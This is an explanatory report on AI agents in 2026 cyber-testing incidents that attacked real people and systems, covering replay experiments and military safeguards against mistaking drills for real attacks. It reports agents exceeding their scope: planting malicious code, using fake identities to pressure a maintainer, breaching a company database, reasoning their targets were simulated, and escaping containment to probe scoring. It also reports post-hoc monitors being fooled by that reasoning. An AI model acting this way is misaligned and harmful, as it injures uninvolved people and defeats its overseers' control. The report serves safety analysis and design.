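AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. AISI left internet access on so that the agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

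In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one effort, so the number of runs better indicates how often the problem arose.

AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent concluded in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. The two conclusions are compatible, because real people also play the enemy in military exercises. A model can be right that a person is real and wrong about whether that person has agreed to take part.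 This distinction should make no difference to a robot with live ammunition, because it must not shoot someone who has agreed to play the enemy either.

The difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions misled the agent into believing that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

#### The cases that Anthropic disclosed

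On 30 July, two days after AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic disclosed three cases from its own hacking exercises, and it added a fourth in September. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions were in effect a false exercise marker, because they led the models to expect a closed exercise when the models could reach real systems.

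In two of the cases, the models' own accounts suggest that confusion about what was real played a part. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. In its chain of thought, it generally described the internet as simulated throughout. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

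The other two models were mainly wrong about what belonged to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company's website, but the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target, so the model assumed it was allowed to attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it mistook an outsider's computers for part of the exercise. It had first tried to abandon the task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command for giving up did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

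Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they had acted recklessly.

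Its main evidence came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response the original agent had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to be probable signs of a real system, while the original agent had clearly done so for only 1 percent. The original agent had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

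Some of this gap is less damning than it looks, because the researchers asked the copies whether each response was real, and nobody had asked the original agent. The original agent also had instructions that ruled out internet access, which the copies hadn't seen, so it had a fair reason to expect a simulation at first. That reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated over nearly 1,900 actions. But when the researchers paused the transcript at successive points and asked the model about real-world effects, the rate at which it acknowledged them fell from a peak of about 88 percent, soon after it had settled on its plan, to almost zero by the time it published the software.

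A search of about 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity. This doesn't give an error rate, because most of those transcripts presumably came from models that had no open connection and no reason to attack anyone.

#### A different motive at OpenAI

Reports often group these cases with the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the causes differed. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, Anthropic's had internet access because of a mistake, and AISI had allowed access on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

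The OpenAI agents' motive was different too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. If so, they had presumably recognised that they were in a test, but this did not protect Hugging Face.

### Telling a model that its target is real

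If Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer only because it thought the person was simulated, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in October by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, which it then relies on. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly suggested the maintainer was simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator produced all the responses, so the replay could not harm anyone.

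With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack or prepared for one in every run, even with all 16 pieces added.

The researchers then added a section that explicitly prohibited the model from attacking, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They were right to be concerned that it continued at all. Still, the prohibition stopped the model in most runs, which 16 facts about the maintainer had failed to do.

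Anthropic's experiments with the transcripts of its own cases support the same conclusion. At one stage, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 11 percent of runs. Clearer signs of a real system raised this to about 88 percent, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. With Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model had already identified it as real. It acted against the company's website in about 69 percent of replays. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut this to about 23 percent, mostly harmless browsing, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

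One result seems to conflict with AISI's. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that a computer was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped using that route in every run, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic's line was in the latest response and AISI's additions were in a long summary. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. A briefing at the start of an exercise may therefore have little effect on a model by the time it has to decide.

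#### Reasons that all pointed one way

AISI also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of bad argument in their answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file written for AI programming assistants as a sign that someone had planted the project, though many real programmers keep such files. In 17 percent, it argued that a proper exercise would never send it against an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be one. This treats the existence of a safety rule as evidence that nobody has broken it. The same argument on a firing range would be that the figure ahead must be a dummy because people aren't allowed in front of live weapons.

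Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model was more likely to reach a conclusion if it helped finish the task. They note that Mythos 5 argued this way more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it. Motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect because it relies on the model's own words and the researchers could not examine its training. Anthropic, which could examine the training, found no single root cause.

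The replay is also limited because its maintainer was simulated, so a model that said so was right, whatever its reasons. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often. They think the problem is small for Mythos 5, which is reasonable because that model had already attacked a real person in July.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a mismatch between their answers and their conduct. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the mismatch depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models showed a clear mismatch.

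### Newer models

To test whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model could attack an outsider. The results below, from Järviniemi and colleagues, are shares of each model's runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that the computer's responses were fabricated | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
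| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | 89% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | 24% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | under 10% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | under 10% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | under 10% | harmful or out of scope |
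| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | under 10% | practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its working text in 153 of 200 runs.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. It is therefore unclear whether they became more careful or only better at noticing when someone was checking.

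The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1 percent or less. Neither set of figures could be used to estimate the rate of harmful actions in a different task, let alone by a robot.

A model that recognises a test may infer that someone is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well. If it infers only that its targets aren't real, it has an excuse to do as it likes. This difference may explain the results from 2025 and 2026, in which Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it called a scenario a test, while Mythos 5 called its targets simulated and attacked them. A model that recognised a drill might therefore hold its fire because instructors were watching, or shoot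 freely because it assumed that nobody could get hurt.

The same excuse can mislead a supervisor. Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. They were like a second officer checking a warning on a screen fed by the same computer. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

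### Two faults that need different remedies

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. An armed robot would be an exception, because using force is part of its job. The comparison is loose in other ways, because the agents in Anthropic's cases worked for 10 to 34 hours, long enough to become committed to a plan, while a robot might have seconds. A robot would also judge a person by sight and sound, which these studies did not test.

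A model that misjudges the context needs better information. The clearest example is the internal research model, which backed off in 5.5 percent of unchanged replays but in every replay where Anthropic's researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real. A robot should get this information from outside the model, because the agents were poor at working it out from their surroundings. The information also has to be true. Anthropic's models started from a false statement about their internet access, and a robot wrongly told that its weapon was unloaded would be in a similar position. Keeping test and live systems technically separate reduces the damage if the information is wrong.

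Better information does little to restrain a model that judges the context correctly and goes ahead anyway. Mythos 5 could answer that a real person would suffer, but it continued. The experiments suggest that a clear prohibition close to the moment of decision and an easy way to stop help more. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. Similarly, a guard robot could count a patrol as successful even if it engaged no target, so that it wouldn't treat holding fire as a failure.

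Neither measure is reliable enough for a live weapon, since even a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack failed in 3 of 25 runs. AISI (2026) concluded that its own test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A robot's designers would likewise have to ensure that the weapon can't cause harm if the model misbehaves.

To find out whether a robot's model misjudges the context or fails to act on a correct judgement, testers could show it the same scene, such as a man running towards a gate with a rifle, and change only whether he is an actor in a drill, a player in a game or a real intruder. They would ask the model who the man is in some runs and record whether it tries to fire in others, because asking could change what it does. A model that fires on the actor has misjudged the context if it calls him an intruder, and has failed to act on a correct judgement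 if it calls him an actor. The testers would also have to use a simulated or disabled weapon, which the model might detect.

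## Marking simulated data and checking identity

Mythos 5 had to infer from its surroundings whether its targets were real, and it did so badly. Designers can remove the need for this inference by supplying the answer through a channel they control. The simplest way is to keep simulated data off the live system, so that every track on it is real. If training requires mixing simulated and live data, the simulated data need a label that stays attached as they pass between computers.

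### Test networks and one-way links

The strictest way to separate simulated data from real data is to use a test network with no connection to live weapons, like the facility that NORAD opened in 1980. Simulated data that loses its label there endangers no one. But crews can't practise there on the equipment they would use in a real attack, and faults in that equipment may stay hidden until an attack happens.

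A one-way link lets real radar data feed a simulator but stops simulated tracks from getting back. It can be built in hardware, for example as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. *Integrated Live Virtual Constructive Technologies Applied to Tactical Aviation Training* (Lechner and Huether, 2008) describes a training arrangement in which data flows in this direction. Aircraft in flight report their positions to simulators on the ground, and no simulated forces appear in the cockpit. This helps the people in the simulators, but Lechner and Huether rate its value to the pilots as low.

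To give pilots and ships' crews more opponents, trainers now send simulated tracks into real equipment. They call this live, virtual and constructive training. "Live" means people in real equipment, "virtual" means people in simulators, and "constructive" means computer-generated forces. It has been a major part of American carrier strike groups' joint training since 2016, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. It is attractive because real opponents are expensive and some modern weapons fly farther than the training ranges extend.

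Simulated tracks can be very convincing. In November 2014, the radars of three F/A-18s over China Lake, a navy test range, showed eight simulated Russian Su-27 fighters. *Link-16 has aircrew surrounded at NAWCWD*, from the navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, said the aircrew "would never know the difference". A director at Cubic, which makes such equipment, similarly told Halldale's *True Blended Air Combat LVC Training* that pilots cannot tell real from synthetic contacts beyond visual range. Both were promoting the technology, and neither described an experiment in which pilots tried to tell the difference. But developers are aiming to make the tracks indistinguishable, so a designer shouldn't rely on the pilot to notice which ones are simulated.

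The Aegis system on American warships can process real and simulated tracks at the same time, but the self-defence system on American carriers and amphibious ships is specifically designed to prevent this. The Saratoga incident makes that restriction look like a sensible safeguard, though the Naval Institute article treats it as a nuisance that exercise planners have to work around.

Crews put their combat systems in training mode for these exercises, and two navy commands have to ensure that no weapon can launch by accident. If a crew sets the systems up wrongly, the systems can "fall out of training mode". The article describes this as disruptive but not necessarily unsafe, which is probably right if the simulated tracks disappear at the same moment. If the tracks stayed on the screen after the weapons returned to normal operation, the crew would see a simulated attack while able to launch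 real missiles.

Trainers can also "guise" a real aircraft by overlaying simulated features on it, so that ships in training mode detect a different, more threatening craft. The label "simulated" is then only partly accurate, because the aircraft is real. A missile fired at a wholly simulated track will usually hit nothing, but one fired at a guised aircraft could kill its pilot. A marker therefore has to show separately whether the attack is staged and whether anyone is at that position.

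### Safeguards in the cockpit

In 2007, Boeing flew an F-15E fighter against four simulated enemies that appeared on its radar display. Lechner and Huether describe several precautions. A filter on the ground kept stray data from reaching the aircraft. The real radar kept running in the background, and the crew could not switch on the training mode while it was tracking a target for designation. Either crew member could turn the training mode off instantly. The engineers also added a horizontal line to the simulated tracks to distinguish them from real ones.

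Students and instructors objected to the line because students who could see which enemies were simulated might treat them differently. The engineers used the line anyway and recommended further study.

A designer could partly satisfy both sides by hiding the marker from the pilot while the weapons computer still checks it. The training would stay realistic, and the computer could block the release of a live weapon at a marked track. But if the marker went missing, nobody in the cockpit could notice.

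A later Air Force project, SLATE, put the simulation equipment in a pod that the aircraft carries. The U.S. Navy has also tested it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Airborne LVC Training* (Call and Lechner, 2018) explains that the pod contains a guard, a device that controls which data may pass between networks with different levels of secrecy. A guard could also block any simulated message that lacked a marker. However, the guard in the pod was only a demonstration, and its makers did not seek security approval for it. In 2018, live aircraft were still kept off the Air Force's main simulator network because its approvals did not cover them.

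### Labels in public warnings and simulators

The Common Alerting Protocol, a format for public warnings maintained by the standards body OASIS, has one of the clearest markers of simulated data. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* requires every message to have one of five status values.

| Status | Who should act on the message |
|---|---|
| **Actual** | Everyone to whom the sender addressed it |
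| **Exercise** | Only the designated participants in the exercise |
| **System** | The alert network itself, for its internal functions |
| **Test** | Nobody; recipients disregard it |
| **Draft** | Nobody, in its current form |

These values specify how to handle a message, which is slightly different from specifying whether the event is real. Google's *AlertStatus* defines "Actual" as a real event, but OASIS defines it only as something that all targeted recipients can act on. The difference would matter for an armed machine, because participants should act on a message marked "Exercise", and a launcher could be a participant. The launcher would need a further rule that acting in an exercise never includes firing.

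Military simulators mostly exchange data in another format, Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS). *Top 10 DIS V8 Improvements* (Call and Murray, 2024) traces it to an American research programme of the 1980s. According to JDBE's *DIS Data Dictionary*, each message starts with a 96-bit header. Eight of those bits hold an exercise identifier, one of 256 possible numbers, which must be unique to each exercise running on the same network at the same time. Receivers can use the identifier to ignore other exercises, and a diagnostic tool from ASTi (2010) can also filter traffic by it.

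The identifier distinguishes exercises from one another but doesn't mark them as simulated. On a network of simulators, no one needs that label because everyone knows what the network is for. But that knowledge isn't passed along when a message moves to a different network.

Programming documents from MAK, which makes simulation software, describe an additional header field that classifies a message as live, virtual or constructive. This field is closer to what a weapon would need, but "live" here means a real aircraft or vehicle, which may be playing the enemy in a drill.

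Much less is public about Link 16, the jam-resistant radio network that American and allied forces use to share tracks. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) predicted that nearly 5,000 ships, aircraft and other platforms would have it by 2015, but gives only an overview of its messages. *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* (2026), an unofficial reconstruction from public sources, lists identities for an air track from "friend" to "hostile", but none for an exercise. It describes that list as incomplete, and the official standard may well have a separate exercise marker. The public evidence doesn't show how reliably one system passes such a marker to the next.

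### One simulated bomber in three systems

Suppose a simulator creates an enemy bomber for exercise number 7, a gateway passes it to a ship over Link 16, and the ship forwards it to a command post on land. This route is invented, but its weaknesses come from real formats and products.

The first weakness is in the simulator. MAK's *VR-Link API Documentation for DIS* describes two functions for sending a message. One sends a copy with the exercise identifier and the time filled in. The other presumably sends the message with whatever values the program has already set. A programmer who uses the second and forgets to set the identifier might send the bomber's message with an old or default number. Participants in exercise 7 would then not see the bomber, but participants in another exercise might.

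The gateway then converts the bomber into a Link 16 message. Simulators add an extra header to such messages when exchanging them, which *Ersatz MIL-STD-6016* describes as a simulation-only construct that is never transmitted over the air. When the gateway removes the simulation headers, it also removes the evidence that the bomber came from a simulator. Unless the gateway sets a marker in the Link 16 message itself, the ship receives an ordinary hostile track. Boeing avoided this in 2007 by putting whole DIS messages inside Link 16 packets and unpacking them aboard the F-15E, but an ordinary ship would lack the software to do this.

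A command post's display may not show an exercise marker even when the marker arrives intact. The Department of Defense's *Common Warfighting Symbology* (2008) provides codes that computers use to exchange map symbols. Esri's guide to converting these codes, *Creating military features from standard messages*, lists several for exercise tracks but marks two as "not currently supported": "Joker", for friendly craft playing suspicious ones, and "Faker", for friendly craft playing hostile ones. These tracks are the most likely to alarm someone who doesn't know about the exercise.

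Another command post might use Anduril's Lattice system, in which a "simulated" indicator shows the operator that an object comes from a simulation. The group of fields that contains the indicator is optional, and if the conversion software never fills it in, the bomber will look like a real object. Anduril's *Entity* also defines a field called "is_live", which means that an object is active in the system. A simulated bomber can therefore be "live" in Lattice, and a programmer who equates this with "live" in DIS would mark it as real.

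Converting labels between formats can also force a choice that neither format's designers intended. In NIEM, an American government data model, *mo:OPEXCodeSimpleType* has six values for military events, including "reconstruction", "simulation" and "training". The public warning format has no equivalent for a reconstruction of a past attack. A programmer who converted it to "Exercise" would be telling participants to act on it, and one who chose "Test" would be telling everyone to disregard it.

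These failures are all accidental, but an enemy could also forge a marker. No field in the DIS header proves who sent the message, so anyone able to transmit on the network could use the number 7. Disguising a real bomber would be harder, because the enemy can't attach a label to its radar echo. The enemy would have to send a simulated track with the same position and course as the bomber, and the ship's computer would have to merge the two and keep the label.

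### What a missing marker should mean

Markers will sometimes go missing, so designers have to decide how a system should treat data without one. If it treats unmarked data as real, a lost marker can make it mistake a drill for an attack. Treating unmarked data as simulated would make it ignore real missiles, since their radar echoes never have a marker.

The public warning format requires each message to include a status, so receivers don't have to guess whether it is real or an exercise. The language field is optional, and receivers assume American English if the sender leaves it out. A wrong assumption about language does little harm, whereas one about status could start an evacuation during an exercise or prevent one during a real attack. A receiver can reject a message that has no status and return an error to the sender, but in a real attack that message might be the only warning.

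The system can avoid much of the conflict by keeping warnings separate from permission to fire, as American code words partly do. It can treat an unmarked track as real by sounding an alarm, waking the crew and pointing sensors at it, without treating the track as sufficient grounds to fire. The table shows one version of this rule.

| Marker on the track | Warning | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| **Exercise, confirmed by a second source** | Show it as part of the exercise | Blocked |
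| **Exercise, unconfirmed** | Sound the alarm and report the doubt | Blocked until someone settles the doubt |
| **None** | Sound the alarm as for a real attack | Blocked until separate evidence shows that the attack is real |

In the earlier worked example, the machine fired at every unmarked track. Under this rule, it would have reported all 1,989 of them and waited. The drawback is again delay, since a missile could hit the ship while the crew looks for separate evidence. The rule therefore suits peacetime and training areas best. A captain who expects an attack would probably want to relax it, and the ship would then depend again on somebody knowing whether there was an exercise.

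### Questions and replies between aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) provides information about the object itself. The side that may shoot uses an interrogator to send a radio signal, and transponders on friendly craft reply.

Before a mission, crews load the same secret key into the interrogator and the transponder. The interrogator sends a coded question, and the transponder uses the key to check that it came from a friend. If so, it calculates a reply that depends on both the question and the key. The interrogator makes the same calculation and compares the results. Because the question changes each time, an enemy gains little by recording a reply and replaying it. Repeated questions also make guessing unlikely to work. If a random reply had a 1 in 16 chance of being right, five correct replies in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million tries.

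The keys expire after a set period so that a captured transponder soon stops giving valid replies. But if a friendly pilot takes off with yesterday's key, the aircraft's transponder can't give a valid reply either, even though it isn't faulty.

For decades, American and allied forces used a system called Mode 4 to identify friendly aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, it had severe limits, including short range, interference from civil air traffic control and replies that garbled one another. Its successor, Mode 5, has stronger encryption and delays each reply by a random interval so that replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap.

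Mode 5 also adds lethal interrogation, a final identity check before a weapon fires. A friendly transponder answers it even in standby, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. A pilot can therefore stay electronically quiet for most of a flight and still avoid being shot at. Lethal interrogation would not have helped the Tornado in 2003 if a power failure had disabled its transponder.

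### Why silence does not prove an enemy

A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply can have many causes. The aircraft may be an airliner, which has no military key. On a military aircraft, the transponder may have failed or have the wrong key, or the aircraft's own wing may block the signal. The fault may also be in the interrogator.

Silence is especially weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when friends greatly outnumber enemies. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friends to enemies in Iraq in 2003 at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if 98 percent of friendly aircraft reply correctly and no enemy does, there will be 80 silent friends for each silent enemy, so a silent aircraft has only about a 1 percent chance of being hostile. Even if 99.9 percent of friends replied, there would be four silent friends for each silent enemy.

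IFF also can't establish whether an attack is staged. A friendly jet on a mock bombing run may give a valid reply, and a weapon that never fires at aircraft giving valid replies would spare it whether or not the attack was staged. This protection is useful, but many exercise opponents may lack it. Contractors fly some of the "enemy" aircraft in American exercises, and those aircraft may not have military transponders. Nor may target drones. A simulated track has no transponder, so it will give no reply, like a real missile, unless the software also simulates a reply.

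### How Mode 5 performed in tests

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found early problems with Mode 5. In 2005, it reported that approval of the system's encryption computers was late because the basic reply "was considered vulnerable to spoofing", meaning that an enemy might imitate a friend. Engineers had an approved solution but had not yet tested it. The navy's tests had also produced false targets. A year later, DOT&E found that each service was developing its equipment separately, with no coherent plan for buying or testing it. DOT&E warned that some of the equipment might not work together or prevent friendly fire.

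DOT&E reports that tests up to 2009 still showed false targets, inadequate reliability and "track swapping". The last term appears to mean that the system could attach one aircraft's identity to another's track. This may be worse than no reply, because it could both protect an enemy and expose a friend. The navy's components later met their performance thresholds, and the navy approved full production in July 2012, according to DOT&E.

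The most informative public result comes from a two-week test off the American east coast in June 2013, in which American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. Equipment on many aircraft, including F-15s and F-16s, worked together well. Patriot and Aegis, the ground and ship defences that might have to shoot at those aircraft, had the most trouble, and both needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. The details are classified, but DOT&E adds that Aegis could not start on time because the published instructions for switching on its interrogator were wrong.

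During the test, some command centres could identify an aircraft with Mode 5 but could not pass the result directly over Link 16, because not all systems had adopted the latest version of the message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the identifications afterwards by a complex method that would have been too slow for a crew deciding whether to fire. An exercise marker could get lost in the same way if one ship had newer software than another.

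DOT&E wanted Patriot and Aegis to return for another joint test, then expected in 2017 or 2018. The Pentagon aimed for full operational capability by the 2020 budget year. Public documents do not make clear whether the two systems passed. The Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, had repeated IFF failures in 2024, but the navy has not published enough to show whether they were related to the 2013 faults.

### What a digital signature proves

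A digital signature can make a marker much harder to forge. The sender uses a private key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes "Actual" to "Exercise" in transit, the check fails. OASIS designed its warning format to work with signatures.

A signature proves that the holder of the key sent this exact message, but not that the message is true. In Hawaii, the officer who sent the false alert was using the proper terminal, so a signature on it would have been valid. A signature would also have been valid on the test data that an Australian ground station transmitted as real in March 1980.

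When a gateway converts a signed message into another format, the original signature no longer matches, so the gateway has to sign the new version itself. Receivers must then trust the gateway, where the exercise marker is most likely to get lost. An enemy could also replay an old signed exercise message during a real attack, unless receivers check its time and serial number.

Radio links also have limited space for signatures. One message on SLATE's link holds 768 bits, and a common modern type of signature takes up 512 of them, or two-thirds. Designers can use a shorter code based on a shared secret key, but then anyone who captures a device with that key can forge messages from any other device that uses it.

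### Software that looks for unfamiliar data

Some monitors flag inputs that differ too much from the data used to build them. Such a monitor could have flagged the illogical missile counts from NORAD's faulty chip in June 1980, but probably not the realistic simulated attack of November 1979.

A monitor might spot a simulation because it is too perfect. In 2007, the F-15E's test pilot called the simulated radar's detections "almost too good", which Lechner and Huether say is a common complaint about simulators. But they regard it as a defect to fix, and each improvement would make the simulation harder to spot. AI models do not reliably detect simulations either. Most of those in AISI's hacking exercises rarely noted that the computer's responses were fabricated.

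Real attacks are rare, and an enemy may use a weapon that nobody has recorded before, so designers may build the monitor largely from exercises and simulations. Such a monitor could pass a simulated attack as normal and flag a real one as unfamiliar. It is safer to treat a flag as a reason to check the data than as evidence that an attack is fake.

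## Physical barriers and human confirmation

Markers and IFF replies protect people by correcting how a crew or a computer identifies them. If the correction never arrives, people are safe only if the weapon can't fire, can't reach them, or needs approval from someone who knows they aren't a real target.

### Ammunition that cannot kill

Soldiers in mock battles usually fire blank cartridges, while lasers on their rifles register hits on sensors their opponents wear. Fighter pilots can carry a captive training missile, which has a working seeker but no rocket motor. The pilot can lock onto a target and press the trigger, but the missile stays on the wing. The exercise loses little realism, because everything looks and sounds the same until a real missile would launch. Removing only the warhead protects people much less, since the missile still flies.

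American forces paint practice rounds blue so that loaders can recognise them, but a tired loader can still take a live round from the wrong box. A second person should therefore check the weapon before the exercise starts.

A ship without live missiles can't defend itself, and it won't have time to rearm. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. A fleet can reduce this risk by keeping one armed ship out of the exercise to watch for real attacks. That ship's crew would need the best information about the drill, because only they could kill a participant by mistake.

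### Keys, plugs and end-stops

A firing key or safety plug breaks the electrical path to the weapon until somebody restores it. On the Saratoga, the crew who believed the attack was real could also turn the plugs, so the plugs gave no protection against their mistake. The plugs would have worked much better if an officer running the drill had held them, because the missile crew would have had to ask for them, and the request would have revealed the mistake. The removable key on a factory robot's mode selector works similarly.

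Adding a second lock helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests, because one misunderstanding can lead people to open both. Suppose crews mistakenly try to fire 10,000 times, and each of two locks fails to stop 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, about one attempt gets past both locks. But if a shared misunderstanding leads people to open both locks in 20 of the attempts, about 21 get through. Giving the keys to people with different information would therefore prevent more mistaken firings than adding a third lock to the same console.

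End-stops limit how far a gun can turn. A firing cut-out lets the gun turn freely but breaks the firing circuit when the barrel points in a forbidden direction, such as at the ship's own mast. At Lohatla, the nearest targets were 1,500 metres away. If they were spread over 200 metres, covering them needed an arc of less than 8 degrees, while the next gun in the line was about 90 degrees to the side. Stops 30 degrees either side of centre would have left the crew plenty of room to aim, with almost no effect on the exercise.

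Fixed stops are less useful on a ship, where attackers can come from any direction and friendly aircraft move. The jet that the Yūgiri hit was towing a target, which followed it through the same part of the sky. A cut-out for that area would have had to block the gun until the jet was clear.

### Limits on area and time

A long-range missile needs a very large safety area. The missile that apparently hit Flight 1812 had flown 154 miles, and a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, or about two-fifths of the Black Sea. Limiting the flight time is more practical. At its average speed, the missile would have covered about 70 miles in 100 seconds, so a self-destruct timer set to that time would have destroyed it less than halfway to the airliner. The timer would also have limited the crew to practising at shorter ranges.

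Area and time limits may be the only controls left after the launch of a drone that chooses its own target. In January 2026, a small drone at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people set the limits and started the mission, and that a standby pilot did not intervene. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn.

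If the map limited where the drone could attack, it was a useful barrier, because people outside the boundary would have been safe even if the software misjudged them. But the public accounts don't make clear what the map restricted or what the drone would have done at the boundary. The developer's article, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), doesn't mention a map. It also names a different drone and different targets, so it may describe another flight.

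A boundary matters because the drone, as Scaleout describes its software, scores everything it has detected and pursues whatever has the highest score. If the target disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position to look for it again. In a drill, a friendly radar truck playing an enemy one could get the highest score, and the software would have classified it correctly. A boundary would protect the truck only if the truck stayed outside it. The drone also has to know where it is. Scaleout reports that the estimated position of a target came within one or two metres of the true one, but lists GPS drift as a source of error. Jamming could make such errors much larger, so a boundary in software needs a wide margin.

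Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck them without a person making the final decision. Ukraine has not confirmed this and officially says it doesn't field such weapons. If the claim is true, nobody could have called the drones back after they cut the link, even if they had learned that the people below were friendly.

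### Words, checklists and second approvals

Standard wording takes the least effort of the procedural measures. Saying "exercise" before each order takes about a second, and it reaches people who missed the briefing. It can fail, as it did in Hawaii, where a recording included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill".

In a read-back, the receiver repeats an order so that the sender can catch errors. On the Saratoga, repeating "arm and tune" would have been less useful than stating the result, such as "live missiles armed and ready to leave the ship", which the officers would have understood immediately.

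A checklist before the exercise can cover details that no one person is likely to remember, such as who is on watch, what each launcher contains and how far away the target ship must be. It should also include a phrase that stops the exercise. American pilots use "knock it off", which anyone in the exercise can call. The phrase works only if the people with live weapons can hear it, and the missile crew on the Saratoga could not hear the command centre's main circuit.

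Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before a weapon fires. This safeguard can fail if the second person repeats the first person's error. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "tally two", apparently meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement. Maclean's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2017) argues that the pilots' choice of identification friend or foe (IFF) mode also contributed and that the official inquiries missed its importance.

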